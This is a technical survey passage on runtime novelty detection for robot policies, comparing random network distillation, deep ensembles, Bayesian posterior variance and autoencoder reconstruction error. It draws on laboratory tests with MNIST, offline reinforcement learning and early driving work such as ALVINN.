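A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random initializations. Engineers use the variance of the networks' outputs as an uncertainty estimate, because where the networks disagree, they presumably had too little data to determine the answer. For a robot, each network would be a separately trained copy of the policy.

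In the infinite-width setting, a member h trained on labels yᵢ ends at

h(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) yᵢ + h₀(x) − Σᵢ aᵢ(x) h₀(xᵢ),

where h₀ is its output before training. The first sum is the same for every member. All the disagreement comes from the other two terms, which have exactly the form of the RND error. But RND starts from the difference between two random networks, and if they share an architecture, that difference has twice the variance of one network. Hence

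½ · E[(f(x) − g(x))²] = Var[h(x)],

where E is the average over random starts. Zanger and colleagues leave out the factor of one half in the corollary that first states this equality, although its proof divides by 2, and they include it in a later theorem. The factor doesn't change the ranking of inputs, or the alarms if the threshold comes from calibration rollouts, but anyone who reads the score as a variance needs it.

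Burda and colleagues had already informally suggested a version of this link, assuming an unbiased ensemble. They started from an earlier method that adds a fixed random function to each ensemble member before training. If every label is zero, the trainable part has to cancel the random function, which amounts to distilling it. On this reading, each output of an RND network is one ensemble member, and the error is the ensemble's uncertainty about a function that is zero everywhere. The newer result is a proof, but only for infinitely wide networks.

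The equality shows that RND approximates ensemble variance with a fraction of the computation, but not that ensemble variance is the right quantity to measure.

### How many outputs the networks need

The equality holds for an average over random initializations, but a robot team draws its networks only once. Averaging the score over a network's m outputs reduces the effect of that single draw, because in the infinite-width limit the outputs are statistically independent even though they share hidden layers. The averaged score therefore follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom (the distribution of a sum of m squared independent standard Gaussian numbers), and its standard deviation is √(2/m) times its mean.

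| Outputs m | Relative spread of the score | Ensemble with the same spread |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71% | 5 networks |
| 32 | 25% | 33 networks |
| 512 | 6% | 513 networks |

The last column follows from Zanger and colleagues' theorem that half the RND score of m outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of m + 1 separately trained networks. The sample variance of an ensemble of five is thus a very noisy estimate of its ideal value. Increasing m in RND only requires widening the last layer.

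The spread can make a detector rank two inputs in the wrong order. If their expected scores are 1.0 and 1.5, and they are far enough apart that their errors are independent, a detector with 32 outputs gives the less novel input the higher score about 13% of the time. With 512 outputs, this happens a few times in a million. Rerunning the detector doesn't help, because both networks are fixed and the same input always gets the same score. Averaging over consecutive camera frames helps little, because nearby inputs have correlated errors.

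In networks of ordinary width, the shared hidden layers can make the outputs depend on each other. The effective number of outputs is then smaller than m and the spread is larger.

### A target that gives a Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over functions, and conditions it on the data. What remains is the posterior. Its variance at x measures how much the functions that fit the data still differ there. If the prior is Gaussian with covariance k, and the data contain no noise, the posterior variance is

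k(x, x) − k(x, X) k(X, X)⁻¹ k(X, x).

The simplest case has single numbers as inputs, one training point at 0, and the Gaussian kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2). Since k(x, x) = 1 for every x, the posterior variance at x is 1 − exp(−x²/2)² = 1 − exp(−x²).

| x | Posterior variance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1.00 |

The variance rises with distance from the training point and then levels off, so an input at 3 scores almost the same as one at 30. Distant inputs always score high with this kernel, which is not true in the linear case.

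Gaps in the data also score high if they are wide compared with the kernel's range. The variance at the midpoint is 0.96 with training points at −2 and 2, and 0.35 with points at −1 and 1. These figures illustrate the formula but don't predict how a particular detector will behave, because an actual network's kernel is not Gaussian and its range depends on the architecture.

Standard RND does not produce a posterior variance, because κₑ and Θ are different kernels. If κₑ equalled Θ, the variance formula would collapse to the Bayesian one. Zanger and colleagues achieve this by changing the target. They split Θ into a part from the last layer's weights and a part from all the earlier weights. The output is a linear function of the last layer's weights, so the last-layer part equals the predictor's initial covariance κ. The target only has to supply the rest. The recipe is:

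1. Compute the gradient of the predictor's output at x with respect to its weights, using their starting values.
2. Draw a random vector with one entry per weight, and set the entries for the last layer to zero.
3. Use the inner product of the two as the target's value at x.

The target is still a fixed function of x, and the predictor trains on it as usual. In the infinite-width limit, each output's error is now a posterior sample minus the posterior mean. The expected squared error equals the posterior variance, without the factor of one half. Adding one output's error to a separate estimate of the posterior mean gives a complete posterior sample, so m outputs give up to m independent samples.

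This posterior assumes a specific prior with covariance Θ. The variant also requires computing a gradient for every new input, though common libraries can do this efficiently. The robot detectors of Römer and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues use ordinary random targets, so the Bayesian result doesn't cover them.

### The score does not depend on the actions

The variance formulas don't depend on the training labels. In the one-point example, the variance at x = 1 is 0.63 whether the label at 0 is 3 or −7. For an RND detector trained on observations, the labels would be the demonstrated actions, so its score measures how well the data cover an observation, not whether the policy's action there is right.

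Suppose a recording error swaps the commands for opening and closing the gripper in every demonstration, but the camera images are correct. The policy will learn to open the gripper when it should grasp. The RND networks are trained only on the images, so the error doesn't change them. At the moment of the grasp, the image is familiar and the score is low. The score can rise only after the wrong action has led to a scene that the demonstrations don't contain. If a robot misses a hole by two millimetres and the image looks ordinary, the score may never rise.

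Even when the input includes the generated action chunk, as in Xu and colleagues' detector, the score cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one that resembles the demonstrations.

Repeating an example also has no effect in these formulas, because the error at a nominal input is zero after exact training whether the data contain one such example or a thousand. A single odd demonstration therefore makes nearby inputs look familiar. Zanger and colleagues note that adding a noise term to the kernel matrix allows for noisy labels, and the number of repetitions then matters. If the noise variance is 1 in the one-point example, the posterior variance at 0 is 0.5 after one observation and 0.1 after nine. Standard RND has no such noise because its target network always produces the same output for a given input.

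At infinite width, the variance of an ensemble of policies doesn't depend on the actions either, because Θ stays fixed during training and the members cannot learn features suited to the task. In ordinary networks, the features do adapt to the labels, so the members' disagreement can depend on how hard the actions are to learn. An RND detector trained only on observations has no access to that information, so with such networks the two methods may well score novelty differently.

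### The effect of the input's length

Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output. If a ReLU network has no biases, the same holds for the whole network: for any positive c, f(cx) = c f(x). When both RND networks are of this kind,

‖f(cx) − g(cx)‖² = c²‖f(x) − g(x)‖².

This holds at any width and stage of training. It appears in the infinite-width formulas of Zanger and colleagues, where both kernels are proportional to the lengths of the two inputs when the biases are zero.

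The score is therefore the squared length of the input times a number that depends only on its direction. Suppose nominal embeddings have length 10 and their directions contribute at most 0.001, so that nominal scores reach 0.1. A novel embedding whose direction contributes 0.02 scores 2 at length 10, but at length 2 it scores only 0.08, which is within the nominal range, so it looks familiar. Zhou observed that classifiers tend to produce smaller activations on unfamiliar images, which makes this a practical concern, though whether policy encoders behave the same way remains to be shown.

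Long inputs cause the opposite problem, because a ReLU pair without biases that has zero error at a nominal input also has zero error at every positive multiple of that input. A pair that fits (1, 1) exactly therefore gives (10, 10) a score of 0, as the linear networks did.

There are three obvious remedies:

- Give both networks random biases. In the infinite-width formulas, each layer's biases add a constant to the covariance, so the initial mismatch no longer vanishes for short inputs. The target's biases have to start at non-zero values, because nothing changes them later.
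- Divide each embedding by its length. This removes the effect completely, but it also throws away the length, which may itself be a sign of novelty.
- Normalise each entry, as Burda and colleagues do.

Normalising each entry subtracts the mean of the data, which shifts the problem from inputs near zero to inputs near that mean. If the data form two equal clusters, the mean lies midway between them, and normalisation turns it into a vector of zeros. Two networks without biases both output 0 for that vector, so the score is exactly 0 at a point that no demonstration came near. The Mahalanobis distance from the mean is also 0 there.

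Clipping can hide novelty too. In the diagonal example, each coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.58, so normalisation turns (10, 5) into roughly (17, 9). Clipping at 5 then gives (5, 5), which lies on the diagonal, so a linear RND detector would score it 0.

### Estimates that err on the high side

The equality with ensembles requires infinite width, exact training and matching architectures. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee for random targets that suits ordinary networks better. Its method draws functions from a prior, trains networks to fit them on the data, and uses the remaining error as the uncertainty estimate. The paper proves that these estimates are conservative, meaning that they never underestimate the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm.

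The predictor is trained on the target's values only at the nominal inputs, so its output at a new x is in effect a guess of g(x) based on those values. The posterior mean is the guess with the smallest average squared error, and that error is the posterior variance. The predictor's average squared error therefore cannot be lower than the posterior variance, whatever the network's width or the length of its training.

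In the one-point example, a predictor might learn the target's value at 0 and output that value everywhere. Its average squared error at x is then 2 − 2 exp(−x²/2).

| x | Best possible guess (posterior variance) | Predictor that repeats g(0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.73 |

A particular random target can still give a score below the average over targets. With a single output, a squared Gaussian error falls below its mean about 68% of the time. A detector that should rarely underestimate uncertainty therefore needs several outputs or a safety margin.

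A conservative estimate can still be useless. In the example, a predictor that always outputs 0 satisfies the bound, but its average squared error is 1 at every x, including the training point. Ciosek and colleagues therefore also prove that the estimates converge to zero as the amount of data grows. A detector needs both properties, because nominal scores must fall while novel ones stay high.

The bound has a limitation that more data won't remove. The posterior describes uncertainty about the random function g, under the prior that generated g. That uncertainty applies to the robot's task only if the correct actions vary with the input in roughly the way a random network's outputs do. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior variance would then be the same for both functions, because it depends only on the inputs. But correct actions can change abruptly, for example when the gripper touches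 an object, and a random network may vary smoothly there. The score would then be low even though the demonstrations provide little information about the right action.

The bound also does not rule out the blind spots described above. If the target is a ReLU network without biases, its value at (1, 1) determines its value at (10, 10), so the posterior variance at (10, 10) is zero. Under this prior, a score of zero there does not underestimate the variance, even though the robot has never been in that situation.

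### What the theorems leave out

Zanger and colleagues checked their equality numerically on networks of finite width. They trained two-layer networks on ten random points in three dimensions and evaluated them at 5,000 others. As the width grew, the scores of one RND network with 512 outputs approached the variance of 512 separately trained networks. Those 512 networks were trained on values of a made-up function that the RND network never received, so the test also supports the claim that the labels don't matter. However, ten points in three dimensions are a much smaller and simpler dataset than thousands of camera images, and Zanger and colleagues describe the behaviour of practical networks that learn features as an open question.

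The equations also assume gradient descent in infinitely small steps on all the data at once, whereas engineers usually train on small batches. They assume a fixed dataset as well, which is a problem in reinforcement learning, where new data arrive continually, but suits imitation learning, where the demonstrations are complete before the detector trains.

Early stopping weakens the contrast between familiar and novel inputs. If training of the Bayesian variant in the one-point example stops when half the mismatch at 0 remains, the variance at x is 1 − 0.75 exp(−x²). This is 0.25 at the training point instead of 0, 0.42 at x = 0.5 and 0.99 at x = 2. The score at 2 is then 2.4 times the score at 0.5, compared with 4.4 times after full training. The result is no longer the noise-free posterior variance, but the equality with ensembles still holds if the ensemble members stop at the same time,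 because the interpolation weights change identically for both methods.

Many detectors also use a different architecture for each network, such as the deeper predictor that Römer and colleagues chose. The first theorem allows this, but half the expected squared error then no longer equals the ensemble variance. The expected squared error is instead the sum of the variance of an ensemble of networks built like the predictor and a term that measures how badly such networks interpolate the target. On average, the score is therefore at least as large as the ensemble variance, but it can be more or less than twice as large. If the target's outputs are large or vary quickly, the second term dominates, and the score mostly reflects the choice of target.

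If the two networks receive their input from a trained encoder, the theorems still apply with x as the embedding, but distances between embeddings depend on what the encoder learned. An encoder trained together with the policy learns from the demonstrated actions, so those actions indirectly influence the score. The encoder may place two scenes far apart because they call for different actions, or close together because they call for the same one, which could make the score more relevant to the task. Using a trained encoder could also make the score worse, because the encoder has already fitted the training images and new nominal images may land slightly away from them. The theorems don't establish which effect is larger.

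## Laboratory tests on data whose novelty is known

Most of the results so far concern idealised networks. Laboratory tests use ordinary trained networks, and the experimenter decides which inputs are novel, for instance by keeping one kind of image out of the training data. The experimenter can then check the score directly, without judging whether or why a robot failed.

### Autoencoders on points in a plane

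With two-dimensional data, an experimenter can plot the reconstruction error over the whole plane and look for low values far from the training points. Bouman and Heskes did this with three synthetic datasets: 100 points from one Gaussian distribution, 100 points from each of two Gaussians, and a noisy sample of points along the curve x₂ = x₁². Most of their networks had layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units, so the bottleneck held one number. For the curve they also trained a larger network, with layers of 100 and 20 units on each side of the bottleneck. They called a reconstruction nearly perfect if its mean squared error was below 0.1.

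| Training data | Activation | Low errors away from the data |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster | ReLU | A region well outside the data, with lower errors than much of the area the data occupy |
| Two clusters | ReLU | A region between the clusters |
| Curve, both networks | ReLU | Even larger regions beyond the data |
| One cluster | Sigmoid | None: the good fit stops at the outermost points |
| Two clusters | Sigmoid | A band between the clusters, with lower errors than many training points |

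The larger network had enough capacity to follow the bend in the curve, but it still reconstructed points far beyond the curve's ends. The blind spots that the linear theory predicts therefore also occur in small trained networks. Bouman and Heskes describe these datasets as tabular and base their conclusions about tabular data only on them. We can't tell from the plots how common these blind spots are in an embedding with 64 or more dimensions.

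### Searching for images the network copies too well

Bouman and Heskes also trained autoencoders on images of a few of the MNIST digits, again with a bottleneck of only two numbers, so the possible codes form a plane. They decoded each point on a grid in that plane into an image, passed the image through the autoencoder and measured the reconstruction error.

One network learned the digits 4, 5 and 7. At the code (−4.2, −5.2), outside the region of the training codes, the decoded image had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47, about 600 times as high. The decoded image shared some features with the training digits but did not look like any of them. Another network learned 0 and 1. A code on the border between the two groups produced a blend of both digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images. (These errors are presumably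 sums over pixels, since pixels between 0 and 1 cannot have a mean squared error above 1. The ratios are the same either way.) For each network, any threshold that accepts even one training image would also accept the decoded image.

However, this search method favours such images. A decoded image is one of the network's own outputs, so the network can reproduce it as long as the encoder recovers the code it came from. Bouman and Heskes note that a real image with the same code may have a different error. A robot's camera will rarely, if ever, record a decoder output.

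The results were also unstable. Whether Bouman and Heskes could easily find a problem depended on the digits chosen and on the random starting weights. In some runs, the low-error regions disappeared after one pass over the training data and reappeared after the next. One low-error region in the network for 0 and 1 contained slanted 1s, which most people would accept as normal.

Bouman and Heskes recommend this kind of search before relying on an autoencoder, using gradient-based optimisation instead of a grid when the bottleneck is larger. A robot team could run the search without failure data, but someone would have to look at the images and decide which are abnormal. Given the instability, finding no abnormal images would be only weak reassurance.

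### Real digits that slip through

Denouden and colleagues, who trained each autoencoder on a single digit, used real images of the other nine digits as novel inputs. They varied the bottleneck from 2 numbers to 798, which is about the number of pixels in the image. These are some of their AUC values for plain reconstruction error:

| Numbers in the bottleneck | Trained on 0 | Trained on 1 | Trained on 2 |
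|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.948 | 0.998 | 0.872 |
| 4 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.900 |
| 8 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.810 |
| 16 | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.827 |
| 64 | 0.944 | 0.998 | 0.696 |
| 798 | 0.905 | 0.998 | 0.652 |

The network trained on 1s detects other digits almost perfectly at every bottleneck size, even one wide enough to pass any image through unchanged. This is probably because a 1 is a single stroke, so learning to copy 1s teaches the network little about copying anything else. A 2 combines curves and straight lines that also occur in other digits. If the same holds for robots, more varied demonstrations will make an autoencoder better at copying scenes that the demonstrations don't contain.

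The AUC can make a detector look more useful than it is. With 16 numbers in the bottleneck, the network trained on 2s has an AUC of 0.827, but its false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95% is 100.0%. If novel images count as positives, which best fits the AUC values, a threshold low enough to flag 95% of the novel digits also flags every familiar 2. This happens when more than 5% of the novel images have lower errors than any familiar one. Those images could be the 1s, which make up more than a tenth of the novel images and are easy to copy. The false positive rate was 99.8% for the network trained on 8s at the best bottleneck size, but only 4.0% for the network trained on 0s.

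Even the better detectors miss some novel images. The network trained on 0s with 16 numbers in the bottleneck has an AUC of 0.979. But Denouden and colleagues show several images of other digits that a person would immediately tell from a 0, yet the network reconstructs them with less error than at least 48% of the 0s held out from training.

### Other datasets and shifted cups

Reconstruction scores can do much better than this. Zhou modified the score to reconstruct the features inside a classifier, and reports a false positive rate of 0.2% at a true positive rate of 95%. The familiar images came from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and the novel ones were crops from TinyImageNet.

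The improvement may come partly from the method and partly from an easier test. Two collections of photographs can differ in sharpness, cropping and typical backgrounds as well as in what they depict, and a detector can use any of these differences.

A detector that separates two photograph collections perfectly could still miss a shifted cup, because the shift changes much less of the image. In an image of 10,000 pixels, a cup covering 200 pixels that moves by more than its own width changes at most about 400 of them, ignoring shadows, and the other 96% of the image is as familiar as before. If the demonstrations included the cup in several places, its new position may also lie between familiar ones, and Bouman and Heskes found low errors in gaps of that kind.

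Knowing how novel an input is also doesn't show whether the policy will fail. A new tablecloth may be highly novel without affecting the grasp, while a cup only two centimetres outside the demonstrated area may make the robot miss.

### RND on rare digits and a video game

In an MNIST test, Burda and colleagues found that the RND error on a rare digit fell as the digit's share of the training data rose, which shows that the RND score responds to the amount of relevant data. They plotted the error against the number of training examples, with one curve for each choice of rare digit.

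But different points on a curve come from predictors with different training data, whereas a robot's detector must rank different images using a single predictor. Burda and colleagues don't report an AUC or an error rate for such a ranking, and it could be wrong even if every curve falls. For example, a 1 has fewer inked pixels than a 0, so its pixel vector has a smaller norm. In networks without biases, inputs with smaller norms tend to have smaller errors, so a 1 might get a low novelty score even if the training data contained no 1s.

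Burda and colleagues also plotted the score during an episode of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a series of rooms. In this episode, the program picked up a torch for the first time, after passing through 17 rooms. Many spikes in the score coincided with events such as losing a life, narrowly escaping an enemy or picking up an object. The torch produced a large spike, and rare events that the program had already encountered several times produced smaller ones. This test is closer to monitoring a robot, because the score has to rank moments within one episode. However, it covers only one episode, and matching spikes to events afterwards doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

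### Comparisons with ensembles

Ciosek and colleagues compared uncertainty estimates from random targets with those from deep ensembles and dropout on image data. Dropout switches off random units in one network and uses the variation in its outputs as the uncertainty. Robotics papers cite this comparison for the claim that RND beats ensembles. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) cites it for the weaker claim that random targets can be a competitive alternative.

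The stronger claim can be true even though Zanger and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks, half the expected RND error equals the ensemble variance. Their equality concerns an average over random starting weights, and a real ensemble contains only a few networks.

For the earlier pair of inputs with expected scores of 1.0 and 1.5, the variance of five infinitely wide networks gives the wrong order about 35% of the time, while RND with 512 outputs does so only a few times in a million. RND would have this advantage only because few teams have the resources to train an ensemble of 513 networks, which would do just as well.

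Ordinary classifiers also learn features from their labels, which the theorem does not account for. As a result, the members of an ensemble may all confidently assign a novel image to the same wrong class. RND never uses the labels, so it cannot fail in this way, but it also cannot learn which differences between images matter for the task.

A win over a small ensemble is a good reason to use RND when computing power is limited. But it doesn't show that RND would beat a larger ensemble, or an ensemble of robot policies, which learn from demonstrated actions instead of class labels.

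### Unfamiliar actions in offline reinforcement learning

A robot's detector may need to score an action as well as a scene. Xu and colleagues, for example, combine the observation and the action chunk into one input. The most direct evidence on whether RND can score both comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns only from fixed recordings.

Such a program estimates the long-term reward of each action and can greatly overestimate it for actions that aren't in the recordings. Anti-exploration discourages unfamiliar actions by subtracting a novelty score b(s, a) from the estimated value of action a in state s. Nikulin and colleagues report that Rezaeifar and colleagues, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2022), found that RND did not separate familiar from unfamiliar actions well enough for this, and suggested that it works without modification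 only for visual inputs and discrete actions, such as the buttons in a video game.

Nikulin and colleagues repeated the main experiment on recordings of a simulated two-legged walker. Both RND networks had the same four-layer architecture and received the state and action as one list of numbers. The researchers compared the scores of recorded actions, recorded actions with different amounts of added Gaussian noise, and random actions. Varying the noise produces different degrees of novelty, so this test is subtler than switching to another dataset. This time RND separated the recorded actions from the altered ones, about as well as an ensemble of 25 networks that estimate the value of actions.

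Nikulin and colleagues found only one relevant difference in Rezaeifar and colleagues' public code, which was that the predictor had two fewer layers than the target. If a predictor is too small to match the target even on the recordings, familiar inputs also get high scores, so their scores differ less from those of novel inputs. This is a plausible explanation, but Nikulin and colleagues couldn't confirm it because the original paper doesn't list its final RND settings.

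A predictor can also be too large. When the inputs were state readings instead of images, Nikulin and colleagues found that a predictor larger than the target sometimes matched the target's output on unfamiliar inputs too, so they kept the two networks the same size. Römer and colleagues used a six-layer predictor with a four-layer target, and their input can be an embedding of just 64 numbers, closer in size to a list of state readings than to an image. It would be worth testing whether the extra layers make their detector less sensitive.

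### Detecting an unfamiliar action and finding a familiar one

Offline learning with the repaired score still went badly. To find out why, Nikulin and colleagues removed the estimated rewards and trained a policy mainly to choose actions with low novelty scores. Recorded actions have the lowest scores, so the policy should have learned to imitate them. But when the target network received the state and action as one list, the policy's actions kept scoring well above the recorded ones, and sometimes moved further from them during training.

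The remedy was to change how the target combines the two inputs. Feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) processes the action into hidden values h and then computes

γ(s) ⊙ h + β(s),

where γ and β are functions of the state and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. With a FiLM target, the policy reached low scores and imitated the recordings. Nikulin and colleagues illustrated the difference with four states, each with its familiar actions in a different corner of a square. With the plain target, the direction in which the score fell was noisy, and it led to the correct corner only from nearby. With FiLM, it led there from anywhere in the square.

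A runtime alarm uses only the score's value, so this problem doesn't affect it. The problem would matter for a robot that tried to correct an unfamiliar action by following the score's gradient towards a familiar one.

The full method with FiLM averaged 85.2 points on 18 simulated locomotion datasets. Three ensemble methods averaged between 84.4 and 85.7, and the best baseline without an ensemble averaged 73.6. One million training steps took 20 minutes with the full method and about seven hours with an ensemble of 500 networks. On a set of maze tasks, the full method averaged 76.6 and the best ensemble 83.6. Nikulin and colleagues tuned the weight of the novelty score separately for each dataset, so these results also depend on being able to try several policies.

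Researchers still disagree about whether standard RND separates inputs strongly enough. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) find in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* that it often does not. They replace the single target network with a distribution of random networks, which implicitly adds an estimate of how often similar inputs have occurred. They report better results than standard RND in both exploration and offline learning. An RND predictor trained to match its target exactly ignores how often each input was repeated, so a frequency estimate could add useful information.

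### A familiar action in the wrong state

An action may be common in the demonstrations but wrong for the current scene. A small example shows how RND could miss this. Let s be 1 if the gripper is over a bin and 0 otherwise, and let a be 1 if the gripper opens and 0 if it stays closed. The demonstrations contain three pairs (s, a): closed away from the bin (0, 0), closed over the bin (1, 0), and open over the bin (1, 1). Dropping the object away from the bin is the pair (0, 1), and

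(0, 1) = (0, 0) + (1, 1) − (1, 0).

If linear RND networks with biases are trained exactly, the predictor matches the target on the three demonstrated pairs. The pair (0, 1) is a combination of those three with coefficients 1, 1 and −1. These add up to one, so the biases cancel too and the mismatch on (0, 1) is also zero. The score therefore stays at 0 when the robot drops the object.

Adding the product s·a as a third input fixes this. The same combination of demonstrated pairs gives a product of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, but the actual product for (0, 1) is 0, so a mismatch remains. FiLM builds such products into the network.

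ReLU networks can respond to combinations of inputs without explicitly multiplying them, so they don't necessarily have this blind spot. But the walker experiment doesn't test for it directly, because Nikulin and colleagues added noise to actions or drew them at random instead of pairing recorded actions with the wrong states.

A robotics team could run that test without failure data by swapping action chunks between different moments of held-out demonstrations and checking whether the score rises. The team would have to exclude swaps between similar chunks, since a similar chunk may still suit the scene.

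## Driving and navigation tests of reconstruction error

A novelty score helps a robot only if it rises when the robot is about to act wrongly. Researchers can check this conveniently in driving by comparing a network's steering with a human driver's at each point on a road. An early test of this kind gave one of the most favourable results for reconstruction error.

### A steering network that redraws the road

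ALVINN, a network built at Carnegie Mellon University, learned to steer by imitating a human driver. Its input was a camera image of 30 × 32 pixels, and its 30 output units represented steering directions. *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (Pomerleau, 1992) added a second array of 30 × 32 outputs and trained the network to reconstruct its input there while it learned to steer. Both sets of outputs used the same small hidden layer, so the network was both an imitation-learned policy and an autoencoder.

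Training took about three minutes. A person drove a quarter to half a mile while the camera recorded several hundred images. The hidden units learned to encode features such as the position of the road edges and lane markings, but there were so few units that the network could not also encode the details of an unusual scene.

Pomerleau scored each new image I by its correlation with the redrawn image R:

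ρ(I, R) = (⟨IR⟩ − ⟨I⟩⟨R⟩) / (σ_I σ_R),

where the angle brackets are averages over the pixels and each σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values in one image. The reconstruction error was 1 − ρ. It is 0 when the copy has the same pattern as the image and 1 when the two are uncorrelated.

He preferred correlation to Euclidean distance because the mean and variance of the image and its copy can change even when the scene is familiar. Suppose three pixels have values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the copy has 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The squared error is 0.12, but the correlation is 1, so the score is 0. Halving the contrast of the copy would not change the score either.

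This can also hide a change that matters. If glare brightens the whole road and the network redraws it at its usual brightness, the squared error rises but the correlation stays the same. Correlation has an advantage with nearly flat images, whose squared error tends to be low. If an almost black image contains only faint camera noise that the copy does not reproduce, ρ is near 0 and the score is near 1. (For a perfectly uniform image, the formula gives 0/0, and the designer has to choose a value.)

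Pomerleau tested the score on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane path and became a two-lane street, with an intersection on the way. At each point he measured the steering error, the difference in turn curvature between the network's response and a person's. Steering error and reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.92. Both were low on an image like those in training and high at a fork and on the two-lane street, neither of which the network had encountered in training.

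The driving system drove faster when the reconstruction was more accurate. It also had a rough map, and if the map showed an intersection ahead, the system took a sharp rise in the reconstruction error as a sign that the vehicle had reached it. Without the map, the system could not have determined from the score alone why the error had risen.

Pomerleau also ran several networks in parallel, each trained on a different type of road, and let the one with the lowest reconstruction error steer. This way, the Navlab test vehicle drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. Choosing the lowest error requires no threshold, but some network always has the lowest error, even on a road that suits none of them. Pomerleau points out that the error is also an absolute measure for each network, so the system can detect such a road.

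### What a correlation along one drive can establish

A correlation of 0.92 means that a linear fit to one error accounts for about 85% of the variance in the other (0.92² ≈ 0.85). But the road type changed along the way, which can produce a high correlation even if the score is useless for comparing images from the same type of road.

Suppose both errors are low on the first half of a drive and high on the second, and fluctuate independently within each half. Let s be the difference between the halves, and w the standard deviation within each half, measured in the same way for both curves. The correlation is then

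(s²/4) / (s²/4 + w²),

which equals 0.92 when s is about 6.8 times w. In this example, the score distinguishes the two kinds of road but doesn't predict which images within each half will cause steering errors. Pomerleau describes his curves as nearly identical, so they may well have matched in detail too. Separate correlations for the one-lane and two-lane parts would have settled the question.

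The images also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Consecutive images from a moving vehicle overlap heavily, so the result depends largely on one change of road and one intersection. Ten drives on different roads would provide much better evidence than ten times as many images from this drive.

Pomerleau compared a network trained on one-lane roads with one trained on two-lane roads. Each had low reconstruction error on images of the road type it was trained on and high error on images of the other type. The training data must therefore have caused much of the difference. If the two-lane images had only been harder to reconstruct, for instance because they contained more detail, both networks would have had higher error on them.

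An unfamiliar road probably caused both the poor reconstruction and the poor steering, so this result does not show that one caused the other. The shared hidden layer may have strengthened the link, because if it failed to encode a road edge, both the steering and the reconstruction lost that information. A separate autoencoder shares no hidden layer with the policy. Pomerleau considered giving the two tasks separate hidden units, in case encoding irrelevant parts of the image made the steering worse, though he had not observed this problem. He left open whether the separation would make reconstruction error worse at predicting steering errors.

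The steering error is also ambiguous at a fork. If the person goes left and the network goes right, the measured error is large, even if both roads are safe.

Pomerleau attributes the method's success to the small number of hidden units and the narrow range of training situations. Both conditions are harder to meet for a robot that must work in many different places. Pomerleau had not tested the method outside driving.

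### Predicting collisions with a safe fallback

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used reconstruction error to decide whether a robot should rely on a neural network that predicts collisions. The network does not imitate a driver, so the results are only indirect evidence about imitation-learned policies.

The idea grew out of a problem in high-speed navigation, where a cautious planner keeps a robot slow by restricting it to the parts of the map it has already observed. Richter's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, replaced this restriction with a learned estimate of the probability that an action would cause a collision. In the first version, a Bayesian model combined training data with a safe prior and automatically relied on the prior when it had little relevant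 data. The robot drove up to twice as fast as with conventional planners, without collisions.

A later version predicted collisions from raw camera images with a deep neural network. Such a network makes a prediction for every image and has no built-in prior to revert to. Richter and Roy argue that ensembles and dropout may not give accurate uncertainty estimates for inputs very different from the training data, so they trained an autoencoder to recognise novel images. The robot uses the collision predictions when an image is familiar and reverts to a safe prior behaviour when it is novel.

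Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, describe Richter and Roy's experiment as a model race car driving through a hallway. Richter and Roy trained a single autoencoder on the training images, with mean squared error as the loss, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training errors. According to Chen and colleagues, the exact threshold mattered little because the errors for familiar and novel images were clearly separated.

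In familiar types of environment, the robot navigated 50% faster than a safe baseline policy. This speedup measures the benefit of the collision predictor, not the accuracy of the novelty score, because a detector that never raised an alarm would allow the same speed. The detector helps by preventing accidents in unfamiliar places.

False alarms do little harm in this design. If the fallback moves at the baseline's speed and false alarms occur during 20% of the driving time, the average speed falls from 1.5 to 1.4 times the baseline. Missed novelty is more dangerous, because the robot continues at high speed on predictions that may be wrong. False alarms are more disruptive for robots that handle objects, which often have no fallback that still completes the task, so an alarm may mean stopping or handing control to a person.

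The fallback also lets the robot collect training data safely in a new environment. Richter combined it with a method that labels the new data automatically, so the robot could start with no training and become familiar with more types of environment over time. The autoencoder has to learn from the new images too, or the robot would keep treating the environment as novel.

This learning may gradually weaken the detector. Richer training data may make the autoencoder better at copying unfamiliar scenes, as in Denouden and colleagues' digit tests. Chen and colleagues report that Richter and Roy themselves expected pixel error to be ineffective when the training images vary more, as they do on real roads.

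### Reconstructing what the steering network uses

A steering network should ignore clouds and the colours of shop signs, but an autoencoder trained on whole images has to reproduce them. Chen and colleagues therefore reconstructed a saliency map, which shows the pixels that contributed most to the steering prediction. They computed it with VisualBackProp, which averages the activations in each convolutional layer and combines them from the deepest layer back to the input. The map highlighted features such as the edge of the road when the steering network had been trained on real steering angles, but not when it had been trained on random ones.

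They also replaced squared error with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the image and its copy. For patches x and y it is

SSIM = (2μ_xμ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)),

where each μ is a mean, each σ² a variance, σ_xy the covariance of the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. A value of 1 means a perfect copy, so low values indicate novelty.

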